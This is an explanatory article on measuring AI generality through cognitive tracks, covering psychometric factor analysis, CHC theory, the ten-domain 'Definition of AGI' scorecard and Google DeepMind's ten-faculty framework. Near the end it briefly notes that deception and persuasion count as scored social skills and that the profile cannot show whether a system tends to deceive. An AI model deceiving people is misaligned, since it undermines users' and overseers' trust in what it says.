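# Splitting General Intelligence into Cognitive Tracks to Measure AI

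## Why divide general intelligence into parts at all?

Cognitive-track frameworks measure how general an AI system is by dividing cognition into parts, such as memory, reasoning, attention and social understanding, and testing each separately. Researchers call these parts domains, faculties or abilities, and "track" covers all of them. The scores, one per track, form a cognitive profile that shows where a system is strong and where it fails. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a profile of ten domains as a measure of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed with a framework of ten faculties.

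Most published evidence about what AI models can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Each benchmark tests a narrow skill, but people tend to treat the score as evidence of a broader ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that researchers routinely report a good score on a set of mathematics problems as a general ability to reason mathematically. But the model may have seen the problems in training, and just changing the names in an arithmetic question can change the result considerably. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted growth curves to the best model scores over time, and the curve for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, flattens at about 94%. The exam barely distinguishes between strong models once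 they all score above 90%.

Averaging many tests into one number avoids some of this but hides a model's specific strengths and weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, an overall score of 57%, but the model got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

Psychologists were debating whether to divide children's intelligence into parts long before anyone asked the same question about software. In *Factorial Studies of Intelligence*, Thurstone and Thurstone (1941) complained that psychologists still described a child's mind with a single index, such as the intelligence quotient, even though two children with the same mental age could be entirely different people. They accepted such an index as long as it was understood to be an average, but objected to the belief that it measured some basic unity in the mind. Psychologists had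 by then been arguing about that unity for 37 years.

### Spearman's correlations

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared how pupils at a preparatory school ranked in classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and the ability to tell two tones apart. He calculated the correlation between each pair of measures. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores move together, with 0 meaning no relation. All fifteen correlations were positive. The highest, 0.83, was between classics and French. Musical talent correlated more strongly with mathematics (0.51) than with telling tones apart (0.40). Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold, and they have found it again across many tests, populations and cultures.

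Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw, in differing amounts, on one "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He estimated that the ratio of this common function's influence to that of everything specific to the subject was 99 to 1 in classics and about even in music. He declined to say what the function was. He also found an exception that later researchers would emphasize. The element shared by two Latin exercises overlapped by only 74% with the element shared by two French exercises, so about a quarter of what each pair shared was specific to that language.

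### A factor analysis of four tests

Factor analysis grew out of this work, and a small invented example shows most of what it does. Suppose several hundred people take four tests: vocabulary, arithmetic, continuing a number series, and repeating digits from memory. Their scores correlate as follows.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Number series | Digit recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
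| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Number series | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

The analyst looks for a factor, an unobserved quantity that could have produced the correlations in this table. Each test has a loading, a number that measures how strongly the test depends on the factor. If one factor is enough, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and number series, then dividing by the correlation between those two, therefore gives the square of vocabulary's loading: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. So vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, and the same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for number series and 0.5 for digit recall.

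Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (the spread in people's scores) that the factor accounts for. That share is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for arithmetic, 36% for number series, and 25% for digit recall, an average of 43.5%. The rest of each test's variance comes from luck and from skills that no other test in the set requires. Many researchers use a similar method, principal component analysis, which does not set that remainder aside first and so gives a somewhat higher average, 57% for this table.

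Krakauer reports that in real batteries of human tests, the first principal component, called the general factor or g, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. A single dimension therefore accounts for a remarkable share of the differences between people on a varied set of tests, but leaves roughly half of those differences unexplained.

Spearman's followers checked whether one factor was enough by splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. If one factor is enough, the product should be the same for every split. Here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168, because the example's numbers were chosen to fit a single factor. L. L. Thurstone (1934), in *The Vectors of Mind*, observed that real batteries rarely pass this check unless someone has chosen the tests carefully or removed the ones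 that don't fit. Suppose arithmetic and number series had correlated at 0.60 instead of 0.42. The single factor would leave about 0.18 of that correlation unexplained, and the analyst would need a narrower factor for whatever else the two number tests share.

### From one ability to a map of abilities

Thurstone accepted that mental tests all correlate positively and that this justifies talk of a common factor, but he objected to giving that factor a privileged position. One can assemble several test batteries that each yield a single common factor, then mix their tests together and find that one factor is no longer enough. He thought choosing one of the original factors as the general one was statistically arbitrary, since an analyst could equally well start from verbal or arithmetical ability and describe everything else relative to that. Later evidence has weakened this objection. Krakauer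 cites a 2004 study by Johnson and colleagues in which the general factors from independently built batteries correlated above 0.95, so in practice different test-makers arrive at nearly the same general factor, or g. But Thurstone's other point, that a single factor leaves too much out, has held up well.

In the 1941 study, Thurstone and Thurstone gave sixty tests to 1,154 eighth-graders in fifteen Chicago schools and analysed the 710 complete records. They considered six "primary" abilities clear enough for practical use: verbal comprehension, word fluency, spatial ability, number, rote memory and induction. Two of the tests both seem to measure vocabulary, but they distinguished understanding words from producing them quickly. The test in which children ticked a synonym for a given word had a loading of 0.68 on verbal comprehension and practically zero on word fluency. The other, in which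 they wrote three synonyms for an easy adjective, had a loading of 0.51 on word fluency and zero on verbal comprehension.

A test can also use numbers without measuring number ability well. A task in which children marked every number larger than its neighbours had a loading of only 0.23 on the number factor. Thurstone and Thurstone warned against judging what a test measures by its content.

The couple had argued hardest for a profile of abilities, but they reported that their six abilities correlated with one another. A further, general factor accounted for most of those correlations. Verbal comprehension depended heavily on this factor (0.72) and rote memory hardly at all (0.14).

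Most psychologists now use a model that includes both a general factor, g, and more specific abilities. The American psychologist John Carroll spent about a decade reanalysing other people's factor studies and in 1993 published a hierarchy with three levels. According to the review *Giftedness*, it had g at the top, eight broad abilities in the middle and more than seventy narrow ones at the bottom. Carroll's broad abilities looked much like a list that Raymond Cattell and John Horn had developed separately, and the merged scheme is called Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Revised versions have as many as sixteen broad abilities.

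Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve novel problems without relying on learned routines, is a broad ability that includes narrow abilities such as induction, which is working out the rule behind a set of cases. Visual processing is another broad ability, and it includes spatial scanning, the skill people use to find a way through a maze. Crystallized intelligence, meaning acquired verbal knowledge, is also broad. The top level contains only g, and the three men the theory is named after never agreed that it belongs there.

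McGrew, who worked with both Carroll and Horn, recounts this history in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023). Horn denied that g was a real ability, Carroll thought it probably was, and Cattell preferred a handful of general capacities to a single one. The test author Richard Woodcock brokered the joint name in 1999 for practical reasons, mainly so that teams working on overlapping tests could talk to each other. Carroll and Horn both came to regret the impression of a formal union, and McGrew now recommends the plural, "CHC theories". A framework that borrows the CHC list of broad abilities therefore has fairly wide agreement behind it, but adding those abilities up into one score for general intelligence involves the part of the theory on which its founders disagreed.

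### What the general factor might be

A factor summarises correlations, and it need not correspond to anything in a person's head. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that would cause the regularity. Hardly anyone disputes that the regularity exists, but whether the capacity does is disputed. McGrew recounts that even Carroll, who leaned towards a biological basis for g, conceded in print that it might be a "mathematical artifact". Psychologists have offered at least four explanations for why scores on different tests rise and fall together.

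The oldest view is that g is a real general ability that each person has in some amount and that affects performance on every test. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* calls this g-theory. Spearman later described the ability as mental energy, and Arthur Jensen proposed that it was the speed or efficiency of the nervous system.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear in test scores even if the mind has no general ability. Suppose the mind contains 100 small, unrelated processes of equal importance, which Thomson's followers call "bonds", and every test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 36 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Because every pair of tests correlates this way, a large general factor appears.

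Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway published in 2016, keeps the idea that tests sample mental processes but holds that the sampling isn't random. Its central premise, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, is that test items require several processes at once, some general and some specific to a kind of content, and that no single process is necessary for every item on every test. The general processes are mostly executive ones, such as updating what one holds in mind or suppressing a distraction. Many tests require them, and they act as a bottleneck. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, strength in one general process cannot make up for weakness in another, but processes within a single content area can compensate for each other.

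Van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that the correlations between test scores grow during development. Abilities may start out unrelated and then strengthen one another. For example, a child with a good memory learns more words, which make reasoning easier, and better reasoning makes new facts easier to remember. Scores would then correlate by adulthood even though the abilities had no common cause at the start.

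All four accounts predict a positive manifold, so finding one doesn't show which account is right. The answer still matters for dividing intelligence into tracks. If g is a single capacity, a ten-track profile largely measures the same thing ten times. On the other three accounts, the separate processes are what really exist, and the general factor is a by-product of tests drawing on the same processes or of how people grow up, so a mind built or raised differently might not produce it at all.

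### How solid is the CHC map?

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. For its limitations, they refer readers to, among others, a 2019 critique by the psychologists Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom. Canivez and Youngstrom mainly argue that the broad abilities, the theory's middle level, often have too little reliable variance of their own after accounting for g to support the interpretations psychologists base on them.

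Results from the other camp show what worries them. McGrew reports an analysis of 46 tests from the Woodcock–Johnson III battery, taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19, which he began with Carroll in 2003 and finished in 2022. It produced a general factor, g, and ten broad ones. Of the 46 tests, 35 had loadings of at least 0.50 on g, but their loadings on the broad factors varied widely. A speed test in which people cross out pairs of pictures had a loading of 0.79 on processing speed, which accounts for 62% of the test's variance. Oral Comprehension had a loading of 0.14 on verbal knowledge, which accounts for only 2%. Some researchers, notably Jan-Eric Gustafsson, find fluid reasoning hard to distinguish from g at all. McGrew's data do not support treating the two as identical, since reasoning had a loading of 0.83 on g and verbal knowledge a slightly higher one. Still, the broad abilities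 clearly differ in how independent they are of g, and a list that gives each of them one line hides this.

Other critics call the theory circular because test authors used it to design successive editions of the Woodcock–Johnson battery, then used data from the battery to confirm it. McGrew, who helped write those tests and is also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, grants that this was a fair description of the early years but considers the charge moot today. One of his reasons is that CHC theory now belongs to the whole research community, which is true but doesn't affect whether the evidence is circular. His much stronger reason is a study of more than 3,900 people who took tests from six different batteries, which supported the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests. However, most major batteries now follow CHC blueprints to some degree, so the evidence may still be partly circular.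 It is reasonable to conclude that the CHC list describes existing human tests well, but less certain that it describes the human mind equally well.

### The two claims behind a track framework

Anyone who splits general intelligence into tracks to measure AI claims that testers can tell the tracks apart and that together the tracks cover general ability.

Thurstone and Thurstone held that a factor should not be added to a profile merely because it has a name. It must prove distinct from the factors already there and stay stable when the experiment is repeated. This standard still seems right, and they dropped their own "deductive" factor when it failed to reappear. McGrew reports that Carroll was fairly willing to infer from a missing correlation that two tasks involve different processes, but much less willing to infer from a strong correlation that they involve the same process.

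A result of this kind also holds only for the population that produced it. Thurstone and Thurstone gave the example of a vocabulary test that measures verbal comprehension in schoolchildren. College graduates would know all the words, so any differences in their scores may reflect how fast they work. If a test can measure different things in children and graduates, it might also measure something different in language models. The human evidence is a good reason to try the CHC divisions on AI systems, but it cannot establish that the divisions hold there.

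It is harder to prove that a list of abilities is complete, because factor analysis can only find abilities that the test-makers thought to include. Three of the sixty tests in the Chicago study involved counting dots, and they formed a separate factor, unrelated to number, that nobody could interpret. Thurstone and Thurstone noted that if the battery had included only one dot-counting test, this factor would have been treated as variance specific to that test. They also wrote that no one knew how many primary abilities there might be. Additions are still being proposed, and McGrew describes a proposal to add emotional intelligence to CHC theory as a separate broad ability.

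## How does the "Definition of AGI" score ten domains?

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the CHC list of broad abilities into a 100-point scorecard. A score of 100% marks the level of one well-educated adult, the standard in their definition of AGI, rather than the combined knowledge of all educated people. They leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. They also leave out economic value, since an iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. By contrast, OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

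Each domain is worth 10 points, and the overall score is the sum. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally because they prefer to stay agnostic about which abilities matter most. They don't give extra weight to skill at unfamiliar problems, which in people strongly predicts performance on other cognitive tests, because that correlation may not hold for AI systems. Within each domain, narrower abilities have fixed shares of the 10 points. The table shows those shares and the scores for GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 model) and GPT-5.

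| Domain | Points within the domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Commonsense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
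| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or layout 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucination 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, spatial scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgment 1 | 0 | 6 |
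| Speed | Ten quick tasks, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 27 | 57 |

### What the domains test

The first three domains cover much of what people learn at school. General knowledge questions include whether a sandwich takes longer to make than a loaf of bread, what caused the Thirty Years' War, and which word comes next when the tester stops "White Christmas" partway through the first line. A model gets both points for science if it earns the top grade in two of three subjects on the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American students take at the end of high school. Reading and writing tasks range from counting the r's in "raspberry" to finding the warranty period in a product manual. Mathematics starts with five-digit arithmetic and ends with calculus in several variables.

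On-the-spot reasoning corresponds to fluid reasoning in CHC theory. The four points for induction depend on Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker finds the rule behind a grid of shapes. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures adaptation. The system must work out a sorting rule from feedback on its attempts, then notice when the rule changes without warning.

Three domains concern memory. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and manipulate it. Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn something new and keep it, so the tester must ask the questions in a new session, typically after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The system might have to reproduce a limerick, encrypt a message with a cipher it learned earlier, or remember that a user likes Oxford commas. Long-term memory retrieval is the ability to recall what the system already knows.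 One task is to list as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute. Another asks for the strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, and the system should answer that he never fought one.

Visual processing covers captioning, finding the odd picture out, mental rotation, mazes, and generating images and short videos. In the auditory domain, a system transcribes noisy speech, determines whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, and identifies the higher of two notes. The speed tasks include copying a passage for 60 seconds and closing browser tabs with a virtual mouse. A system earns each speed point by matching the average well-educated adult, and time spent on needless "thinking" counts against it.

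### Departures from human test batteries

The domains follow the CHC broad abilities fairly closely, but some of their tasks have no obvious place in CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues put theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe, under reasoning. In one item, Mary takes a can of Pringles to a supermarket cashier, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy. Planning is also under reasoning, with items such as fitting three European cities into a 14-day trip using only the available direct flights. They name a matching narrow CHC ability for deduction and for induction, but none for theory of mind, planning or adaptation.

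The "Definition of AGI" has no separate social domain. Theory of mind counts for two points, empathy is part of commonsense knowledge, and recognising facial emotions is part of image captioning. A system could therefore fail every theory-of-mind test and still score 98%, and the ten domain scores alone would show little sign of the problem.

Four of the ten retrieval points are for not making up facts (hallucinating). To earn them, a system must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of very specific factual questions, without searching the internet. The other six points are for producing ideas quickly and freely, which a language model can do well while saying things that are false.

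Image generation is the strangest fit. Hendrycks and colleagues include it as a proxy for imagination and relate it to "imagery", a narrow CHC ability, but they acknowledge that people often need tools to turn a complicated mental picture into a real one. One item is to generate a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which very few well-educated adults could do unaided.

Most of the numerical pass marks refer to benchmarks that AI researchers built, although the stated method is to adapt human test batteries. The paper still uses a few tests designed for people, such as the AP exams, Raven's matrices and the card-sorting test. The human standard also varies by task. Average performance is enough for the speed points, but full marks for induction require the 90th percentile, and the top AP grade often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of students who take the exam. Hendrycks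 and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all of this, not just someone with a college degree. They report no person's score on the whole battery.

### Working memory, point by point

Hendrycks and colleagues divide working memory into ten tasks worth one point each. Two of them use text. In one, the system repeats a short list of words and numbers or answers questions about it. In the other, it carries out instructions on a list, such as appending 40 to 10, 20 and 30 and then reversing the order. Another two tasks use sound, and ask the system to say whether it heard a particular sound effect or voice in an earlier set, and to repeat a sentence in a new way, such as in a deeper voice and as a question.

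Four tasks are visual:

- The system identifies which images it has already seen.
- It edits a picture according to instructions, for example by removing a dock and one of several birds.
- It watches a video of a room and says whether the stove would be to the left, to the right or behind someone facing the kitchen window.
- It answers questions about a film up to three hours long. One question asks what Ben Kenobi says Darth Vader's midi-chlorian count is in *Star Wars*, and the right answer is that the film doesn't discuss it.

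The last two tasks combine different kinds of input. In one, the system remembers which picture went with which word. In the other, called dual n-back, it follows a stream of images and a stream of sounds at the same time and reports whenever an item matches the one two steps earlier. A score of 85% earns the point.

Both models got full marks for text, so a text-only test of working memory would have given them perfect scores. GPT-4 got no other points, while GPT-5 got one visual point and one combined point. GPT-5 therefore scored 4 out of 10, and all six points it missed were outside text. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes the text working memory of current models as comparable with a person's, if not far superior. Khoja is also a co-author of the definition.

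Visual working memory has four points partly because other domains already test some of the other kinds of working memory. Reading comprehension depends on working memory for text, and some of the auditory tasks depend on working memory for sound. As a result, GPT-5's much larger context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) earned it no extra points for working memory. The lists in the text tasks are short enough that GPT-4 could already handle them. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the improvement appears under reading instead, where GPT-5 gained a point for long documents. By contrast, a model that cannot produce images will lose the point for the picture-editing task even if it remembers the picture perfectly.

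### From 27% to 57%

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Reasoning contributed seven of them, mathematics and auditory processing six each, reading and writing four, visual processing four, working memory two and general knowledge one. The version of GPT-4 tested could not take in images or sound, so it scored zero for vision and hearing. At least 12 of the 30 points, those for vision, hearing and working memory, came from adding the ability to handle images and sound. This is progress towards a general system, but it differs from improving at reasoning.

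Of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked, ten were for memory storage and seven for speed. It lost six each in retrieval, working memory and vision, four in auditory processing, three in reasoning and one in general knowledge. Many of these losses depend on where the pass marks are set. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a system must score above 80% on all five of the listed benchmarks. On a subset of one of them, the spatial reasoning test SPACE, Khoja and Hiscott report 43.8% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 70.8% for GPT-5 and 88.9% for the average person. GPT-5 closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and the average person but earned neither point. The score on MindCube, a benchmark for the room-navigation task, also rose without earning points, from 38.8% to 59.7%, because the pass mark is 90%.

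Hallucination is scored the same way but is worth more points. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the SimpleQA questions, far above the 5% limit, so it received none of the four points. A model that hallucinated on 6% would also receive none. Khoja and Hiscott note that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less often, so even in 2025 GPT-5's profile did not describe every frontier model.

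Other losses reflect the form of the question more than the ability the domain is named for. Hendrycks and colleagues present the Raven's puzzles as pictures and as verbal descriptions, each worth two points. GPT-5 got two of the four. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on such puzzles when given a description instead of the image, so GPT-5 probably lost the other two points because of trouble with the images rather than with the reasoning. In the speed domain, it earned points for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, but none for the other seven tasks, several of which involve images, sound or a mouse. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode and note that it often takes a long time to answer in "thinking" mode.

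### Tasks for a grader, not a dataset

Hendrycks and colleagues published a long list of tasks with examples, rather than a fixed exam that a computer can mark. Anyone can give the tasks to a system and judge its answers. A good benchmark score is generally necessary but not sufficient for passing a task, though in some cases it is enough. For example, a model that scores above 95% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, earns both arithmetic points as long as the grader has checked that it did not memorise the answers.

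This has an advantage over a fixed benchmark because a grader can reword the questions, write new ones, or switch to a better test when one comes out. The evidence for an ability can therefore improve without changing the ability's definition.

Two graders may reach different scores. Three points depend on whether the system's voice sounds natural and whether it can converse without long delays or too many interruptions, and neither criterion has a numerical pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues also keep their two sets of Raven's puzzles private, which protects the puzzles from ending up in training data but prevents anyone else from repeating that part of the test exactly. They expect different people to publish their own estimates and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable, so a difference of two or three points between two graders' totals probably means very little.

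GPT-5's total score was 58% in the first version of the paper and is 57% in the current one. The older figure also appears in *AI Safety Newsletter #64* from the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, and in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which considers other ways of averaging the domain scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their examples are all in English, those about culture centre on the United States, and the knowledge tests sample only some subjects. Equal weighting is one reasonable choice among many, and different weights would change the results. They also warn that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. The profile can mislead too, because a system can use a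 strength in one domain to mask a weakness in another.

### Scores since 2025

These scores are out of date, but no full set of scores for a 2026 model seems to exist. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project site still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety launched an online dashboard in late 2025 to track the industry's progress towards AGI by this definition, but the announcement in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* contains no new total. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* also relies on the 57% for GPT-5. In October 2025, Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough.

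The zero for memory storage is also the one that depends most on how a grader reads the rules. A chat product with persistent memory keeps notes about a user and loads them into later conversations, so it could well remember the Oxford commas a week later. Hendrycks and colleagues forbid external tools in this domain and give internet search as their example, but they don't say whether the product's own notes count as an external tool. Five of the ten points are for tasks that a grader can run entirely in text: following a user's preferences, carrying out a procedure, recalling a story, recalling past conversations and repeating a short passage. A good product could get all five points from a lenient grader and none from a strict one.

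The strict reading fits the authors' intentions better. They argue that looking facts up in a database can't replace integrated memory, and they suggest that a real solution might continually adjust the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. But the tasks test only what a system remembers, so a product that reliably passed them should probably get at least some of the points, wherever it stored the information. A blanket zero would need a better justification than it did in 2025.

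GPT-5's zero for adaptation looks even more out of date. The official test requires fewer than 15 errors in card sorting, but Hendrycks and colleagues relate the task to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark where a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A model this good at discovering rules would very likely earn the adaptation point. The gap between its two scores also suggests that results can depend heavily on what a system is allowed to carry over from one step to the next.

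The two points for visual reasoning have been harder to get. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best model scored 50.1% on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, compared with 90.1% for people. A system needs more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, including ClockBench, so poor clock reading alone was enough to keep even the best model at zero for visual reasoning at the time. Later models may have passed 80% on ClockBench.

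## How does Google DeepMind's framework divide cognition and compare it with people?

Hendrycks and colleagues did not report any person's score on their whole battery of tests. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving a large group of adults the same tasks as the AI system. The system's result on each of ten faculties would be the percentage of those adults it outperforms.

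Google DeepMind used human percentiles in an earlier scheme called Levels of AGI, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues presented in *Position* (2023). They rated systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how many tasks it does that well). An "Emerging" system equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Expert" one at least the 90th. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists two higher levels, one at the 99th percentile and one for systems that outperform everyone. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues classed ChatGPT as Emerging because it was competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most tasks.

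Levels of AGI did not provide a standard set of tasks, and it required a system to reach a level on only "most" tasks, so a system could count as Competent despite a serious gap in its abilities. Burnell and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote Levels of AGI, list what to test and treat a marked weakness in any faculty as important. They also compare systems with adults in general, whereas Levels of AGI compared them only with people who had the relevant skill.

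### Eight basic faculties and two composite ones

| Faculty | What it covers | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Taking in and processing sensory information | Recognising objects, following speech, understanding text |
| Generation | Producing outputs | Writing, speaking, moving a mouse, using tools |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions, noticing sudden changes |
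| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Forming concepts, learning from rewards, copying others |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | Remembering facts, events and intentions |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, induction, analogy, arithmetic |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own cognition | Judging one's confidence, noticing errors |
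| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards goals | Planning, suppressing habits, switching tasks |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding solutions in a particular domain | Spotting new patterns, coding, scientific discovery |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding well | Reading expressions, theory of mind, negotiation |

The composite faculties require several basic ones at once. To solve a problem, for example, a system has to understand it, recall relevant knowledge, break the problem into smaller goals, plan the steps and carry them out.

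Burnell and colleagues drew their list of abilities from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, including brain imaging and studies of patients, rather than from the factor analysis of one test battery. This gives them a different kind of evidence for separating abilities. For instance, even if learning skills through practice and learning facts correlate in a healthy population, one can be impaired in a person while the other stays intact.

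DeepMind's tracks differ from the ten domains in the "Definition of AGI". The "Definition" treats mathematics as its own domain, while DeepMind puts calculation and basic algebra under reasoning and harder mathematical problems under problem solving. Theory of mind is a small part of reasoning in the "Definition" but one of three branches of social cognition in DeepMind's framework. Fluid reasoning, a broad ability in CHC theory, is one part of DeepMind's problem solving track.

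The faculties also overlap. The framework lists intuitive physics under both memory, as knowledge, and problem solving, as a type of reasoning. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists often count selective attention and control of one's own thinking as executive functions. So if a system fails a task because it was distracted, an evaluator could reasonably record a weakness in either attention or executive functions.

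### Inside memory and executive functions

Each faculty has a tree of narrower abilities beneath it. The trees for memory and executive functions look like this:

| Faculty | Ability | What it involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | Semantic memory | Commonsense knowledge (general, causal, temporal, spatial, physical) and specialist knowledge (such as law, medicine, history and coding) |
| | Episodic memory | Particular events: their sights and sounds, their order, and where things were |
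| | Procedural memory | The patterns of action that a skill requires |
| | Prospective memory | Doing something planned when the cue comes, such as buying milk on reaching the shop |
| | Forgetting | Removing information that is outdated, wrong or irrelevant |
| Executive functions | Goal setting and maintenance | Choosing goals and keeping to them |
| | Planning | Working out a sequence of future actions |
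| | Inhibitory control | Holding back a habitual response in favour of a suitable one |
| | Cognitive flexibility | Switching between tasks or ways of thinking |
| | Conflict resolution | Choosing an action when information, goals or responses conflict |
| | Working memory | Manipulating information internally, such as rotating an image in the mind |

Burnell and colleagues place working memory under executive functions rather than memory because it coordinates memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. They separate learning from memory by how a system fails. A system has a learning problem if it can recall old facts but cannot take in a correction, and a memory problem if it takes in the correction but later loses it. They admit that the two problems may be hard to tell apart in practice.

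The trees don't assign weights to the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues fixed the points for every narrow ability, but an evaluator using the DeepMind framework has to choose how many tasks test each one. A language model with extensive factual knowledge and no record of last week's conversation could score high or low on memory, depending on how many of the memory tasks are about facts.

### What a system does, not how

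Burnell and colleagues describe what a system can accomplish without specifying how. Morris and colleagues did the same in 2023, when they made "capabilities, not processes" the first of their six principles for defining AGI. The benefit is clearest for memory. Psychologists usually distinguish short-term from long-term memory, but these are mechanisms of the human brain, and an AI system may have nothing that corresponds to them. So the evaluator measures only how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately.

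The same approach helps where the "Definition of AGI" doesn't make clear whether a chat product's stored notes count as memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so the notes would count. They accept that tools can make it harder to tell which ability a test measures.

The framework doesn't follow the principle everywhere. Under it, automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, a distinction that depends on how a system reaches its answer. It also lists "thought generation" under generation, though DeepMind concedes that internal thoughts may be impossible to evaluate. An evaluator who sees only answers cannot apply either distinction with much confidence.

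The ten faculties leave out three things that matter in practice. One is speed. A self-driving car has to recognise a hazard in time, and an assistant that books a flight in a minute is more useful than one that needs six hours. Speed is partly cognitive, since a better strategy saves time, but it also depends on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues therefore want evaluators to record it across all the faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it its own track.

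The taxonomy leaves out creativity because researchers disagree about how to define and measure it. A common definition requires an output to be both new and good, but judgments of quality are subjective and vary by field. The taxonomy does include several of the abilities behind creativity, such as cognitive flexibility and world knowledge.

Propensities are what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. They include its willingness to take risks and how far it acts on human values. The framework leaves them out, but its list of social cognition skills includes deception and persuasion. A system that deceives people skilfully would therefore earn a higher score, and the profile would not show whether it tends to deceive people. Burnell and colleagues call for separate tests of propensities and note that both skills could be harmful.

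### The three-stage protocol

The evaluator starts by giving the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate particular abilities, because otherwise a low score doesn't show which ability is weak. The test items should be kept private, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Tasks should range in difficulty from ones that test the limits of human ability to ones that people find easy and AI systems find hard. Each faculty should be tested in several formats, such as multiple-choice and open questions, because the quirks of a single format can raise or lower scores.

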